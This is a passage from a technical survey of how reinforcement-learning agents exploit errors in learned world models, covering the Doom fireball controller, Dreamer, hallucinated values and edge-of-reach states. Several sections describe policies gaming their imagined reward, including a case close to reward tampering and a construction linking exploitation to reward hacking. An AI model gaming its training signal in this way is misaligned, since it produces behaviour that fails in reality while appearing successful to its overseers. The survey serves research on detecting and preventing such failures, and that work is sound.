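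No such guarantee exists for dynamics models. The paper's counterexample is essentially a robot that moves between two rooms, each with two buttons, and earns 1 whenever it presses the correct button for the room it is in. One policy on the list always presses the correct button, and another always presses the wrong one. The third presses the same button everywhere, so it is right in only one room. The first policy earns the most, the third earns less and the second earns the least, however the robot moves between the rooms. All dynamics models therefore give the same ranking, so no safe model with a different ranking can exist.

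In that task a planner could use any model without harm, so the counterexample disproves the guarantee but isn't a case of exploitation. The model's errors do matter for the robot at the wall, because the model ranks the routes in the wrong order even when the list has only two. Whether a finite list is safe therefore depends on the task, and the paper leaves open which conditions make it safe.

### How exploitation translates into reward hacking

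Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show how to construct a case of reward hacking from any case of model exploitation. They start with two policies, where the first is better under the real dynamics but the model ranks the second higher. They run both under the real dynamics and count how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. The new reward for an action in a state is the second policy's count minus the first policy's. This reward ranks the second policy higher, while the original reward ranks the first higher, so the result is a case of reward hacking. For the robot, the new reward would be positive for pushing against the wall and negative for using the doorway.

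The construction translates between two mathematical problems. Nobody would write such a reward function, and its existence does not make the robot's collision reward hacking in the ordinary sense.

Changing the dynamics model cannot reproduce every change to the reward function. Suppose one reward function gives a robot a reward of 1 for pressing the left button, and another gives it 1 for pressing the right button, wherever the robot is. Switching between them reverses the ranking of the policies "always left" and "always right". No change to the dynamics model can do this, because the robot's location doesn't affect its reward. A reward function can assign any number to any action, but a dynamics model can only change which of the existing rewards the agent reaches.

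### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

The theorem counts a reversal of a billionth of a point the same as a crash. Most reversals may be tiny or involve policies that no agent would arrive at. The result for near-optimal policies addresses only part of this problem. It shows that reversals occur among good policies, but if both policies are within 0.01 of the real best, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.01.

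The paper's fuller answer is a weaker definition with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses a pair of policies and the margin exceeds ε in both worlds. Under this definition safety is possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both worlds if the effective horizon is at most

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

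With ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore makes the safe horizon about nine times as long.

The proof is short. If a pair is ε-exploitable, the two margins add to more than 2ε. This sum equals the model's error about one policy plus its error about the other, and Lobel and Parr's bound limits each error. At δ = 0.01 and h = 11, their bound is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

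A small example shows that the formula cannot be tightened. A robot earns 1 per step for as long as it stays on a ledge. One gait is safe and another has a 1% chance per step of a permanent fall, but the model has the two swapped. Over 11 steps, the safe gait is really worth 11 and the risky one 10, but the model's estimates are 10 and 11.

Whether a tolerance is small depends on the task. The grid robot can earn at most 1 per run, so with ε = 1 none of its mistakes would count as exploitation, including the one at the wall. Its reversal has a margin of 0.39 in reality and 0.34 in the model. To rule out margins above 0.3 at a horizon of ten, δ would have to be at most about 0.0034 at every square, but it is 1 beside the wall.

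Because ε-exploitation requires both margins to exceed ε, it also excludes cases where the model prefers a policy by ε or less, even if that policy is far worse in reality. Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma still limits the real loss, but to 2ε rather than ε.

In practice δ is a crude guide. The paper compares a three-state environment with several models at γ = 0.9, using a family of policies with one adjustable probability. A model with δ = 0.81 reversed policies by at most 0.66. A model that was more accurate by this measure, with δ = 0.64, reversed them by up to 4.35. The theorem allows reversals of more than 8.5 in both cases. A third model, with δ = 0.14, ranked the whole family correctly.

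Whether a particular agent will reach a harmful reversal depends on how it searches, and neither theorem settles the question. The selection effect is a reason to expect trouble, because policies that the model overrates collect at the top of its ranking.

### Accurate models that plan badly

Developers usually judge a dynamics model by how well it predicts held-out steps, which can favour the wrong model. Suppose 1,000 logged steps include a single bump into the wall. Model A gives probability 0.9 to what happened at each step, including the bump, and the rest to a slip one square backwards. Its average loss is 0.105. Model B gives 0.999 to each ordinary step and 0.001 to the bump, and its average loss is 0.008. Model B's loss is 13 times lower, but a robot that plans with it drives into the wall, whereas in model A the only way to the pad is through the doorway.

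Lambert, Amos and colleagues named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to recorded steps with the reward a planner obtained by using it. When they measured accuracy on recordings of expert behaviour, planners using the more accurate models tended to obtain more reward, with many exceptions. When they used data spread over the whole state space, they found no clear trend.

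They also tried to make a good model worse for planning without making it less accurate. They started with a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, then searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward, while penalising any fall in likelihood. The reward dropped to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. Because the changes were deliberate, this proves that such models exist but not that ordinary training produces them. Their ordinary training runs on cartpole data covering the whole state space are better evidence of that. For the models that predict a probability distribution, the planner's reward peaked at a very different stage of training from the one at which prediction error was lowest, so the model with the lowest error was not the best one for planning.

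The mismatch has persisted beyond the small models in these experiments. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) organises the many proposed solutions into a taxonomy, and *Towards Safe World Models* still treats prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions as separate properties. Some solutions, such as MuZero, train the model to predict only values accurately instead of everything.

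Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to steps near the best trajectory. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand. Performance also fell when the training data stayed too close to that trajectory, because the model could not handle small departures from it. The operator who steered the robot clear of the wall collected similarly narrow data.

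## Policies trained inside the model: the Doom experiment and Dreamer

The robot's model had no wall because nobody had logged a collision, but a model can also be wrong about something that appears throughout its log. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of the video game Doom, and it found ways of moving that kept the fireballs from forming. These movements were useless in the real game. This is the first clear case of a policy exploiting the neural network it trained in.

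### A game made of three networks

In the Take Cover task, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games in a row exceeds 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They then trained three networks in sequence. A vision network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network took those numbers and the player's move and predicted the next frame's 64 numbers, along with whether the player would die in that frame. The last network was the policy, which they called the controller. It chose each move from the 64 numbers and the recurrent network's hidden state, and it had only 1,088 parameters, compared with about six million in the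 other two combined.

The controller trained entirely on the recurrent network's predictions instead of frames from the real game. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of the controller and bred new ones from those that survived longest. Survival was the only reward, so the network's death prediction took the place of a separate reward model. Any trick that kept the network from predicting death earned as much reward as dodging.

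In the first experiments, the controller sometimes moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing for the whole game. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads the model into states far from its training data, where its predictions are wrong.

The controller could also read the recurrent network's hidden state, which carried the imagined game's entire memory, whereas a player of the real game sees only the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. The controller couldn't write to the hidden state directly, but each of its moves was an input to the network, so it could use what it read to choose moves that steered that state away from producing fireballs.

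This is close to reward tampering, because the controller's training reward came from the network. But it is better described as model exploitation, because the trick did not affect the score the designers cared about, which was survival in the real game.

### Making the imagined game less predictable

The recurrent network predicted a mixture of possible next frames, each with its own probability. For example, a monster might fire in some of them but not in others. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the imagined game samples from this mixture. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a 5% chance that a monster fires, the imagined game uses 5% at τ = 1, about 9% at τ = 1.3, and about one in six trillion at τ = 0.1.

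Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller nearly always survived to the end in the model but did no better than random play in the game. This is the largest gap in the table, but the controller did little to cause it. The monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did, so every controller survived and evolution had almost nothing to select for. The model was close to what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call trivial. The controller that made fireballs vanish is a better example of exploitation, because it had learned particular movements that worked only in the model.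 Ha and Schmidhuber describe that behaviour but give no separate score for it.

Raising the temperature helped partly because it brought the fireballs back, which gave the controller something to learn. It also made tricks less reliable, because a trick that needs one exact response from the network will often fail if the response varies between draws, whereas dodging works against many different fireballs. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model.

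The added randomness made imagined fireballs move more erratically than real ones, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At a temperature of 1.30, learning became so difficult that the agent's score in the real game fell to 753, although it varied much less from game to game. Raising the temperature also adds randomness everywhere, not just where the model lacks data.

A developer who looked only at scores inside the model would have chosen a temperature of 0.10, which was the worst setting in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by playing real games, so their choice of policy relied on some real experience. They measured the variation between games but not between repeated training runs, so the exact best temperature is uncertain.

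One round of data collection was enough for the Doom task. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating the cycle of real play, model fitting and imagined practice. Dreamer runs this cycle continuously. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports that training the model and then the policy in separate phases works only where exploration is trivial or unimportant.

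### How Dreamer learns

Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the first Dreamer in 2020. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described the third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2025. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. It has a world model, a value function called the critic and a policy called the actor. All three train at the same time while the actor plays in the real environment.

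DreamerV3 represents its situation with a belief state made of two parts, h and z. A recurrent network computes h from the previous state and action, and an encoder computes z from h and the current image. A dynamics predictor also learns to predict z from h alone. In imagination there is no image to encode, so this prediction replaces the encoder's output. Three other networks take the belief state as input. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the run will continue, and a decoder reconstructs the image, which forces the state to retain what the image showed.

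Each imagined trajectory starts from the belief state at a logged step of real experience and runs for up to 16 steps. The algorithm then works backwards through the imagined trajectory and computes a λ-return for every step. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, with the continuation prediction written separately, this is

R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1−λ) v_(t+1) + λ R_(t+1)], starting from R_T = v_T

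Here r is the predicted reward, c is the predicted continuation (1 if the run goes on and 0 if it ends), and v is the critic's value estimate. λ, typically 0.95, sets how much the target relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic. At λ = 0 the target uses one imagined reward and then the critic's estimate, while at λ = 1 it uses all the imagined rewards and the critic's estimate only at the end of the trajectory.

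Suppose the robot's critic starts with a value of 0 everywhere, and the robot imagines three moves to the right from the square beside the missing wall. The last move earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the targets for the three steps, from last to first, are

- R₃ = 1
- R₂ = 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.86
- R₁ = 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.73

With λ = 0, only the last of the three squares would have received a target above zero on this pass. The λ-return carries a reward, whether real or not, back through a whole imagined trajectory at once.

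The critic adjusts its estimates towards the λ-returns. The actor makes an action more likely if the λ-return R was above the critic's estimate v and less likely if it was below. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives. In the real environment, DreamerV3 picks actions directly from the actor, with no search.

The agent cannot make its imagined future more rewarding by changing the world model, because the world model is trained only to predict logged experience. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a designer can keep the model fixed while the policy improves, and that training a model to maximise its own predicted reward would not necessarily make it more accurate. The actor still influences the model indirectly, because its actions affect which experience is logged.

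### Where false reward can enter

A false reward can start in the belief state. The encoder has to compress an image and may drop a small object that matters. Its training also pushes it towards states that are easy to predict, though Hafner and colleagues keep that pressure weak because individual pixels can matter in some games. If a missing object makes two different situations look the same to the agent, the reward predictor and the critic will each score them the same.

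Errors in the dynamics predictor would let the robot through the wall. The predictor's training ignores errors below a fixed threshold, so that training focuses on predicting images, rewards and whether the episode continues. This avoids a degenerate solution in which the state is trivial to predict but contains little information about the image. However, it also leaves small errors in the dynamics without direct correction.

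The reward predictor can produce very large numbers. It spreads probability over a fixed set of possible rewards and predicts their weighted average. The possible rewards are exponentially spaced from about -485 million to 485 million, so one network can handle tasks with tiny and huge rewards. A stray probability of one in a million on the highest value therefore adds 485 to the prediction. Hafner and colleagues found that untrained reward predictors and critics could predict large rewards, which delayed the start of learning. They solved this by initializing the output weights of both networks to zero, which makes the first predictions zero.

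*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) separates the error in the return caused by the reward model from the error caused by the dynamics model. If every predicted reward is off by at most ε, the reward model contributes at most ε/(1−γ). With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, an error of 0.01 per step can therefore change the return by up to 3.3. The paper also shows that averaging over more imagined trajectories cancels random noise in the reward, but not bias if the policy can affect how much of it it collects. A trained reward predictor's errors are mostly bias, because it gives the same wrong answer each time it sees the same state, so imagining more trajectories doesn't reduce them.

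The bound for the dynamics model assumes that errors do not grow by more than a factor of 1/γ per step, with an allowance for the policy's reaction to the error. At γ = 0.997 that factor is about 1.003, so the bound does not apply to any system where small errors grow noticeably. In 525 simple test cases where the assumptions held, the bound was never wrong but was typically 65 times too large.

An error in the continuation predictor matters most in survival tasks such as Doom. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and has a 1% chance of dying at each step. With γ = 0.997, its expected discounted return is about 77. If the model predicts no chance of dying, the imagined return rises to 333. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) describes how a Dreamer-style agent weights each imagined step by the predicted chance of reaching it. If the model makes the opposite error and wrongly predicts that the run will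 end, the agent learns little from the imagined steps after that point.

The critic can pass false value on to other states, and it also supplies most of the return. With γ = 0.997 the effective horizon is 333 steps, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, a 16-step trajectory contains only about 5% of the total, and the critic estimates the rest.

Finally, the actor can overreact to a large false reward that rarely appears. Before each update, DreamerV3 divides the difference between R and v by the spread of imagined returns, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile, if that spread is above 1. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from increasing the divisor and shrinking all the other differences. But this means that a false reward that appears in one trajectory in a hundred doesn't increase the divisor either, so it reaches the actor at almost full strength.

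### Three limits on the damage

DreamerV3 limits these errors by keeping imagined trajectories short, starting them from real states and refitting the model to new experience. Errors have far less time to build up over its 16 steps than over the 2,100 of an imagined Doom game. *Flying on Imagination* (2026), a study of drones with DreamerV3-style models, found that errors accumulated when the drone flew without its sensors and relied on imagined states and depth. It recommends returning to sensor data at intervals on longer flights.

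Short trajectories don't help the robot at the wall, because the log contains the square beside the wall and the false route from there is three moves long.

Fresh data does help, because a policy that exploits the model's error causes real collisions, and training on them corrects the model. DreamerV3 also trains its critic directly on logged rewards, though with less than a third of the weight it gives to imagined rewards.

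This correction works for excessive optimism but can fail for excessive pessimism. If the model wrongly predicts that the doorway is blocked, the actor stops going there and so collects no new data showing that the doorway is open. The correction also requires that the agent can make the mistake in reality without serious harm, as the small robot can when it collides with something but a car could not.

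### What happens when the model stops learning

If fresh data keeps an agent from exploiting its model, stopping the model's updates should expose the agent to the model's errors. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, using DreamerV3 and four other agents that alternate between real play, model fitting and imagined practice. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

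They froze each finished world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch. In a separate experiment, they extended the original training by 50%, with or without further updates to the world model. All scores below come from the real game.

| Agent | Normal training | New policy in the frozen model | Extended training, model updated | Extended training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
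| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

In Pong, every new policy did much worse than the agent whose model it had trained in. Across 26 Atari games, new policies trained in DreamerV3's frozen models scored lower than the original agents in 23, and those trained in STORM's scored lower in all 26.

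A low score in the real game alone doesn't show model exploitation. Lu and colleagues report only the new policies' scores in the real games, not their scores in the model. A policy that scores −21 may have won its imagined matches with impossible bounces, or it may have learned nothing. The second explanation is plausible for STORM, whose Pong model responded poorly to the player's actions and whose new policies averaged exactly zero in 13 of the 26 games. A model that doesn't respond to actions gives a policy nothing to learn, as did the Doom model at low temperature.

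The extended training gives better evidence, because those policies were already competent and only the model's updates stopped. DreamerV3 fell to the lowest possible score. It still played and recorded real games, but the recordings no longer changed the model. Freezing the model also hurt DIAMOND and TWISTER, but STORM hardly changed and Simulus did better. Lu and colleagues regard this as partial support for the idea that continual updates keep the agents working. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are informative.

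They also watched the games that the models generated. These looked consistent under an agent's own policy, but when an outside policy trained in real Pong played instead, balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-flight. This fits the idea that real play corrects the model mainly in the situations that the agent's own policy reaches.

Part of the problem may be that the ball covers very few pixels, so a model can omit it with little loss of image accuracy. In another set of runs, Lu and colleagues gave those pixels extra weight when they trained the models on a fixed log. For four of the five designs, policies trained inside these models did better in real Pong. Policies trained inside DreamerV3's model still lost heavily, but their average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4.

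Having the right data isn't always enough either. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares two DreamerV3 agents, one that learned by playing and one that trained only on the first agent's complete log. The second agent performed worse, probably because it makes mistakes that the first agent didn't, and the log doesn't show how those turn out. Adding exploration data, or letting the second agent interact with the environment, reduced the performance gap.

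### Dreamer 4 and the fixed dataset

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent designed to learn without interacting with its environment. The method is meant for settings such as robotics, where letting a partly trained agent act can be slow or unsafe. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not enter the game until its final test.

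Training had three stages. A large transformer first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. It then learned to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and to imitate the players. In the last stage, the designers froze the transformer and trained the policy and critic on imagined trajectories, each starting from a moment in the recordings.

If this policy learns a false route to reward, no failed attempt will enter the data and correct the model, so the false reward stays available for as long as training continues. Hafner and colleagues partly compensate by penalising the policy for departing from an imitator of human players. If the imitator takes an action once in a hundred times, a policy that always takes it incurs a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6, before weighting, compared with 0.7 for an action that the imitator takes half the time.

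The penalty would help the robot at the wall because the operator never drove right from the square beside it, so an imitator would give that move a low probability. But the penalty is finite, and a large enough false reward can outweigh it. The penalty also does little against a false route of moves that people often make.

Dreamer 4 has two safeguards against overly optimistic predictions. Half of its training clips show a player completing one of the tasks. If the dynamics model were also trained on these clips, its data would show success far more often than it really occurs, and the model might predict success too often. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the dynamics model only on the other half, which they drew evenly from the recordings, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". They also kept information about the current task out of the video prediction, so the policy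 can affect the imagined future only through its actions. Otherwise, a model given the task of finding diamonds could learn to predict that diamonds will appear.

Dreamer 4 also changes how the actor learns by using only the sign of the difference between R and v. A very large false reward in one trajectory therefore pushes the actor no harder than a slight improvement does, but a small false reward that appears reliably still has its full effect.

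Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long games and a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. It did better than the same agent before imagined practice, and the advantage was greater for harder items. The practice was therefore useful on balance, despite any false reward the policy met in imagination.

To test the model separately, a person tried 16 building and crafting tasks inside it and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. This was a good test of ordinary play, but the person was trying to do the tasks and had no reason to search for errors, whereas a policy trained on imagined reward will drift towards any error that increases that reward. The model still had faults that such a policy could exploit. It kept only 9.6 seconds of context, and inventory items sometimes changed. If an item turned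 into the one that the task required, the reward model might count it as obtained. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which uses a reproduction of Dreamer 4, found no significant difference when reward prediction also trained the dynamics.

### How large is the gap between imagined and real return?

The direct way to look for exploitation is to compare the return the model predicts for a policy with the return the policy earns. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) makes this comparison for an agent based on the original Dreamer, with an added planner that adjusts the actor's proposed actions to increase the predicted return. In the test task, Acrobot Swingup, the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright.

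Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly across three training runs with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suggest that the short planning horizon of 15 steps keeps predictions accurate and that replanning after every step compensates for errors. The result is evidence that an agent can be trained in imagination without developing badly inflated expectations. The original Dreamer is a demanding test of this because its actor follows the gradient of the imagined return through the model, which can lead it towards the model's errors.

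It is still a single task, and the agent did poorly on it, with an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. When reward is rare, a model can be right most of the time by predicting almost none. Spieler and Behnke also report the mean difference, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, and they caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) defines a similar measure for DreamerV3. It is the average absolute difference between the rewards predicted over 16 imagined steps and the rewards the agent actually receives. It is meant to detect when something unusual is happening to a trained agent. Because the measure ignores the direction of the error, it cannot distinguish a model that overestimates rewards from one that underestimates them.

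No one appears to have published a comparison of total imagined and real returns for DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4. Their scores in real environments show that they learn useful behaviour, but not how far their imagined returns exceed the real ones. A useful comparison should report the imagined rewards separately from the critic's estimate. Otherwise, an accurate 16-step prediction could hide a large error in the critic's estimate, which supplies the other 95% of the return.

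## Value estimates built on states that never occur

Most of the return that Dreamer's policy learns from is estimated by its critic, and the critic learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The update target for V(s) is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is also an estimate. An error in V(s′) seldom lasts when the agent learns from real experience, because the agent reaches s′, acts, and updates V(s′) based on what follows. But the agent can also imagine an s′ that no real run ever reaches, and then real experience never corrects V(s′).

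### A false value without a false reward

Suppose the grid robot's model predicts that a move to the right from the square beside the wall leaves the robot inside the wall. Call the real square A and the impossible position B. The reward model predicts 0 for this move, which is correct. The value network has never trained on B and happens to output 1 there. Whenever the robot imagines the move, the update pulls V(A) towards

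0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The true value of A is 0.43, because the pad is nine moves away through the doorway. With a step size of 0.1, V(A) rises from 0.43 to 0.74 after ten imagined updates and to 0.88 after thirty. The estimate for the starting corner, one move further back, then rises towards 0.81, although its true value is 0.39. A designer who checked the imagined rewards would find no errors.

The false value need not stay at 1 either. A neural network computes V(A) and V(B) with the same weights, so raising one often raises the other. If V(B) were always 1.2 times V(A), the target would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times V(A), and each round of training would raise the estimate by 8%. Starting from 1, it would pass ten billion after 300 rounds. If V(B) were always 1.1 times V(A), the factor would be 0.99 and the estimate would shrink instead.

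### Chasing value at the border

Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call estimates like V(B) hallucinated values. The idea dates from a 2020 version of the paper. They hypothesize that an agent learns a worse policy when its imagined updates move the values of real states towards those of simulated states. Simulated states that are possible but rarely visited can cause the same problem, because their values have had little training.

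To test this, they built BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the middle and a border of squares that the agent can never enter. Only reaching the goal gives reward. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except for one deliberate flaw, which let imagined moves pass from real squares into the border. They also set every initial value to 1, so the border squares started out looking as good as the goal.

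The agents that updated their value estimates for real squares towards those for simulated squares earned a little reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, their estimates were high for real squares next to the border, where there was no reward. When an agent reached one of these squares, it tried to move into the border instead of turning back towards the goal.

Some of these agents slowly lowered the border values because they also imagined moves that started in the border and led back into the grid. The agents that updated only the real square at the start of each imagined trajectory did not correct the border values this way.

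### Imagining backwards

As a remedy, Aminmansour and colleagues propose running the model in reverse. A predecessor model takes a real state and predicts which state and action might have led to it. The update then changes only the value of the simulated state. If the robot's predecessor model wrongly predicts that the robot came to A from B, inside the wall, the update pulls V(B) towards 0.9 × 0.43, or 0.39, and V(A) does not change.

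The agent can continue backwards from B to earlier states. It must then update the value of each one towards the rewards along the way plus the value of the real state at the end. If it instead updated each state's value towards the next state's value, a trajectory that entered the border and left it would again move a real state's value towards that of an impossible state. In BorderWorld, agents avoided this problem when they imagined a single step backwards, or several steps with the longer update.

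The paper then tested the same algorithms with learned models and no planted flaw on Cartpole, Catcher (a game of catching falling objects) and Puddleworld, where the agent crosses a plane while avoiding puddles. The algorithms that updated towards simulated states did worse than Q-learning, the same learning rule without imagined updates, on Catcher and Puddleworld, but most of them beat it on Cartpole. The multi-step backward method did best overall.

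This shows that imagined updates can harm learning in ordinary tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. In BorderWorld the false values are visible on a map, whereas in the other tasks the paper infers them from which algorithms fail. Multi-step updates also carry reward back faster, which could explain part of the lead. Agents that imagined only one step backwards also avoided hallucinated values, but they did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld.

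Letting the models learn during training helped some forward methods and made some backward ones much worse, but the pattern remained. Unlike a forward model, the right backward model changes as the policy improves, even if the environment stays the same. Several squares can lead to the same square, and which of them the robot probably came from depends on its policy.

### A perfect model can make things worse

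Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that value estimates can go wrong even when the model is exact and never puts the robot inside a wall. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed log. Popular methods start imagined trajectories from logged states and stop them after a few steps, often one to five, to keep model errors from building up.

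Stopping early creates what Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states. With trajectories of k steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Suppose the robot's log contains only its starting corner and k is 3. With an exact model, two squares are reachable in three moves but not in fewer. Their values are used in the targets for the squares before them, but those values are never updated because no imagined move starts from these two squares. The robot could still drive to them in reality.

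The policy makes this worse because it learns to prefer actions with high estimated value. If the network's estimate for one of these squares is too high, the policy steers the agent toward it, and nothing the agent imagines there can lower the estimate.

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model in existing methods with the true dynamics and kept everything else the same. They also tested their own method, RAVL, which trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each target. The estimates tend to differ in states that none of the value functions has trained on, so using the lowest one is cautious in those states. In the table, MOBILE represents the existing methods, a score of 100 is roughly expert level, and the labels describe the policies that produced each log.

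| Simulated robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The collapse occurred because using an exact model removed MOBILE's penalty. MOBILE subtracts this penalty where its model is uncertain, and an exact model has no uncertainty. Sims and colleagues conclude that such penalties had been working largely by accident, since models tend to be uncertain where edge-of-reach states lie. The half-cheetah scores on the medium log hardly changed, so the problem does not cause a collapse on every task.

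Two further tests make the explanation convincing. When the researchers ran the basic method with a learned model and no penalty, value estimates climbed past 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, an estimate that large would require predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step. For the walking robot, the imagined and true rewards both averaged 3.96, so the reward predictions were accurate on average even though the values were off by a factor of millions.

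The other test used a simple task in which the agent moves around a plane under exact dynamics, with trajectories cut from 30 steps to 10. The agent improved at first, then drifted towards the edge of what it could reach, and eventually ignored the reward altogether. When the researchers supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, which made up 0.4% of the states met in training, the agent learned the task.

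Sims and colleagues note that models for these benchmarks are very accurate over short runs. Where models are inaccurate, the edge-of-reach problem may be mixed with ordinary model exploitation.

### Longer trajectories, smaller errors?

An error ε in the value at the end of a k-step trajectory contributes γ^k × ε to the target at its start. At γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. Imagining further ahead should therefore reduce this error, provided the model stays accurate for that long.

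In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models on the same log and let each imagined trajectory run until the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the log. In most tasks, the longer trajectories lasted hundreds of steps. Across twelve datasets of simulated walking and running, their method averaged 80.1, close to the 83.6 of the best cautious method.

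When the researchers lowered the disagreement threshold for stopping trajectories to a level that 10% of the logged steps exceeded, the average fell to 22.5. Across all the benchmarks, scores dropped to nearly zero on 16 datasets, and the agent had severely overestimated its values on each of them.

This seems to conflict with what Jiang and colleagues found, that an agent with little data should plan less far ahead. But they shortened the horizon mainly by lowering the discount factor. Truncating a trajectory keeps the discount factor the same and replaces the rewards after the cutoff with a value estimate. That is safe only if the estimate is more accurate than the model's predictions would have been.

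Long trajectories work less well when the logged data covers few situations. Ni and colleagues' method scored 28.8 on a set of mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, while the best earlier model-based method scored 64.9. In these mazes, contact with the walls is hard to model and reward is rare.

### Search that keeps an error alive

Agents that can act in the real environment should be able to correct overrated states by visiting them. Planning at decision time can prevent this correction. TD-MPC2, an agent that controls simulated robots, plans this way. At the end of each imagined trajectory, it estimates how well its policy network would do from there, but its planner chooses the real actions.

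*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the returns the policy network earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged robot learning to stand, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% too high on two humanoid tasks.

Lin and colleagues explain the cause with a small example. From one starting point, the planner looks a step ahead and finds the best route, which avoids an overrated state. The agent never visits that state, so the overestimate remains. From a different starting point, the same overestimate makes the planner choose a worse route. An agent without search would have gone straight to the overrated state and corrected the estimate. To address this, they train the policy network to stay close to the actions the planner has taken, so that value estimates depend less on untried actions. This improved performance most on the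 humanoid tasks.

Value estimates can also be too low. Spieler and Behnke trained a version of TD-MPC2 without its planner on a running-dog task, then used its value networks to evaluate the behaviour of a much stronger agent. The estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Training with the planner reduced the errors, because the planner's random samples lead the agent to more varied states. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, a 2025 paper on the same agent, also treats the gap between the planner's performance and the policy network's as a sign of poor value estimates.

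### Collapses with other causes

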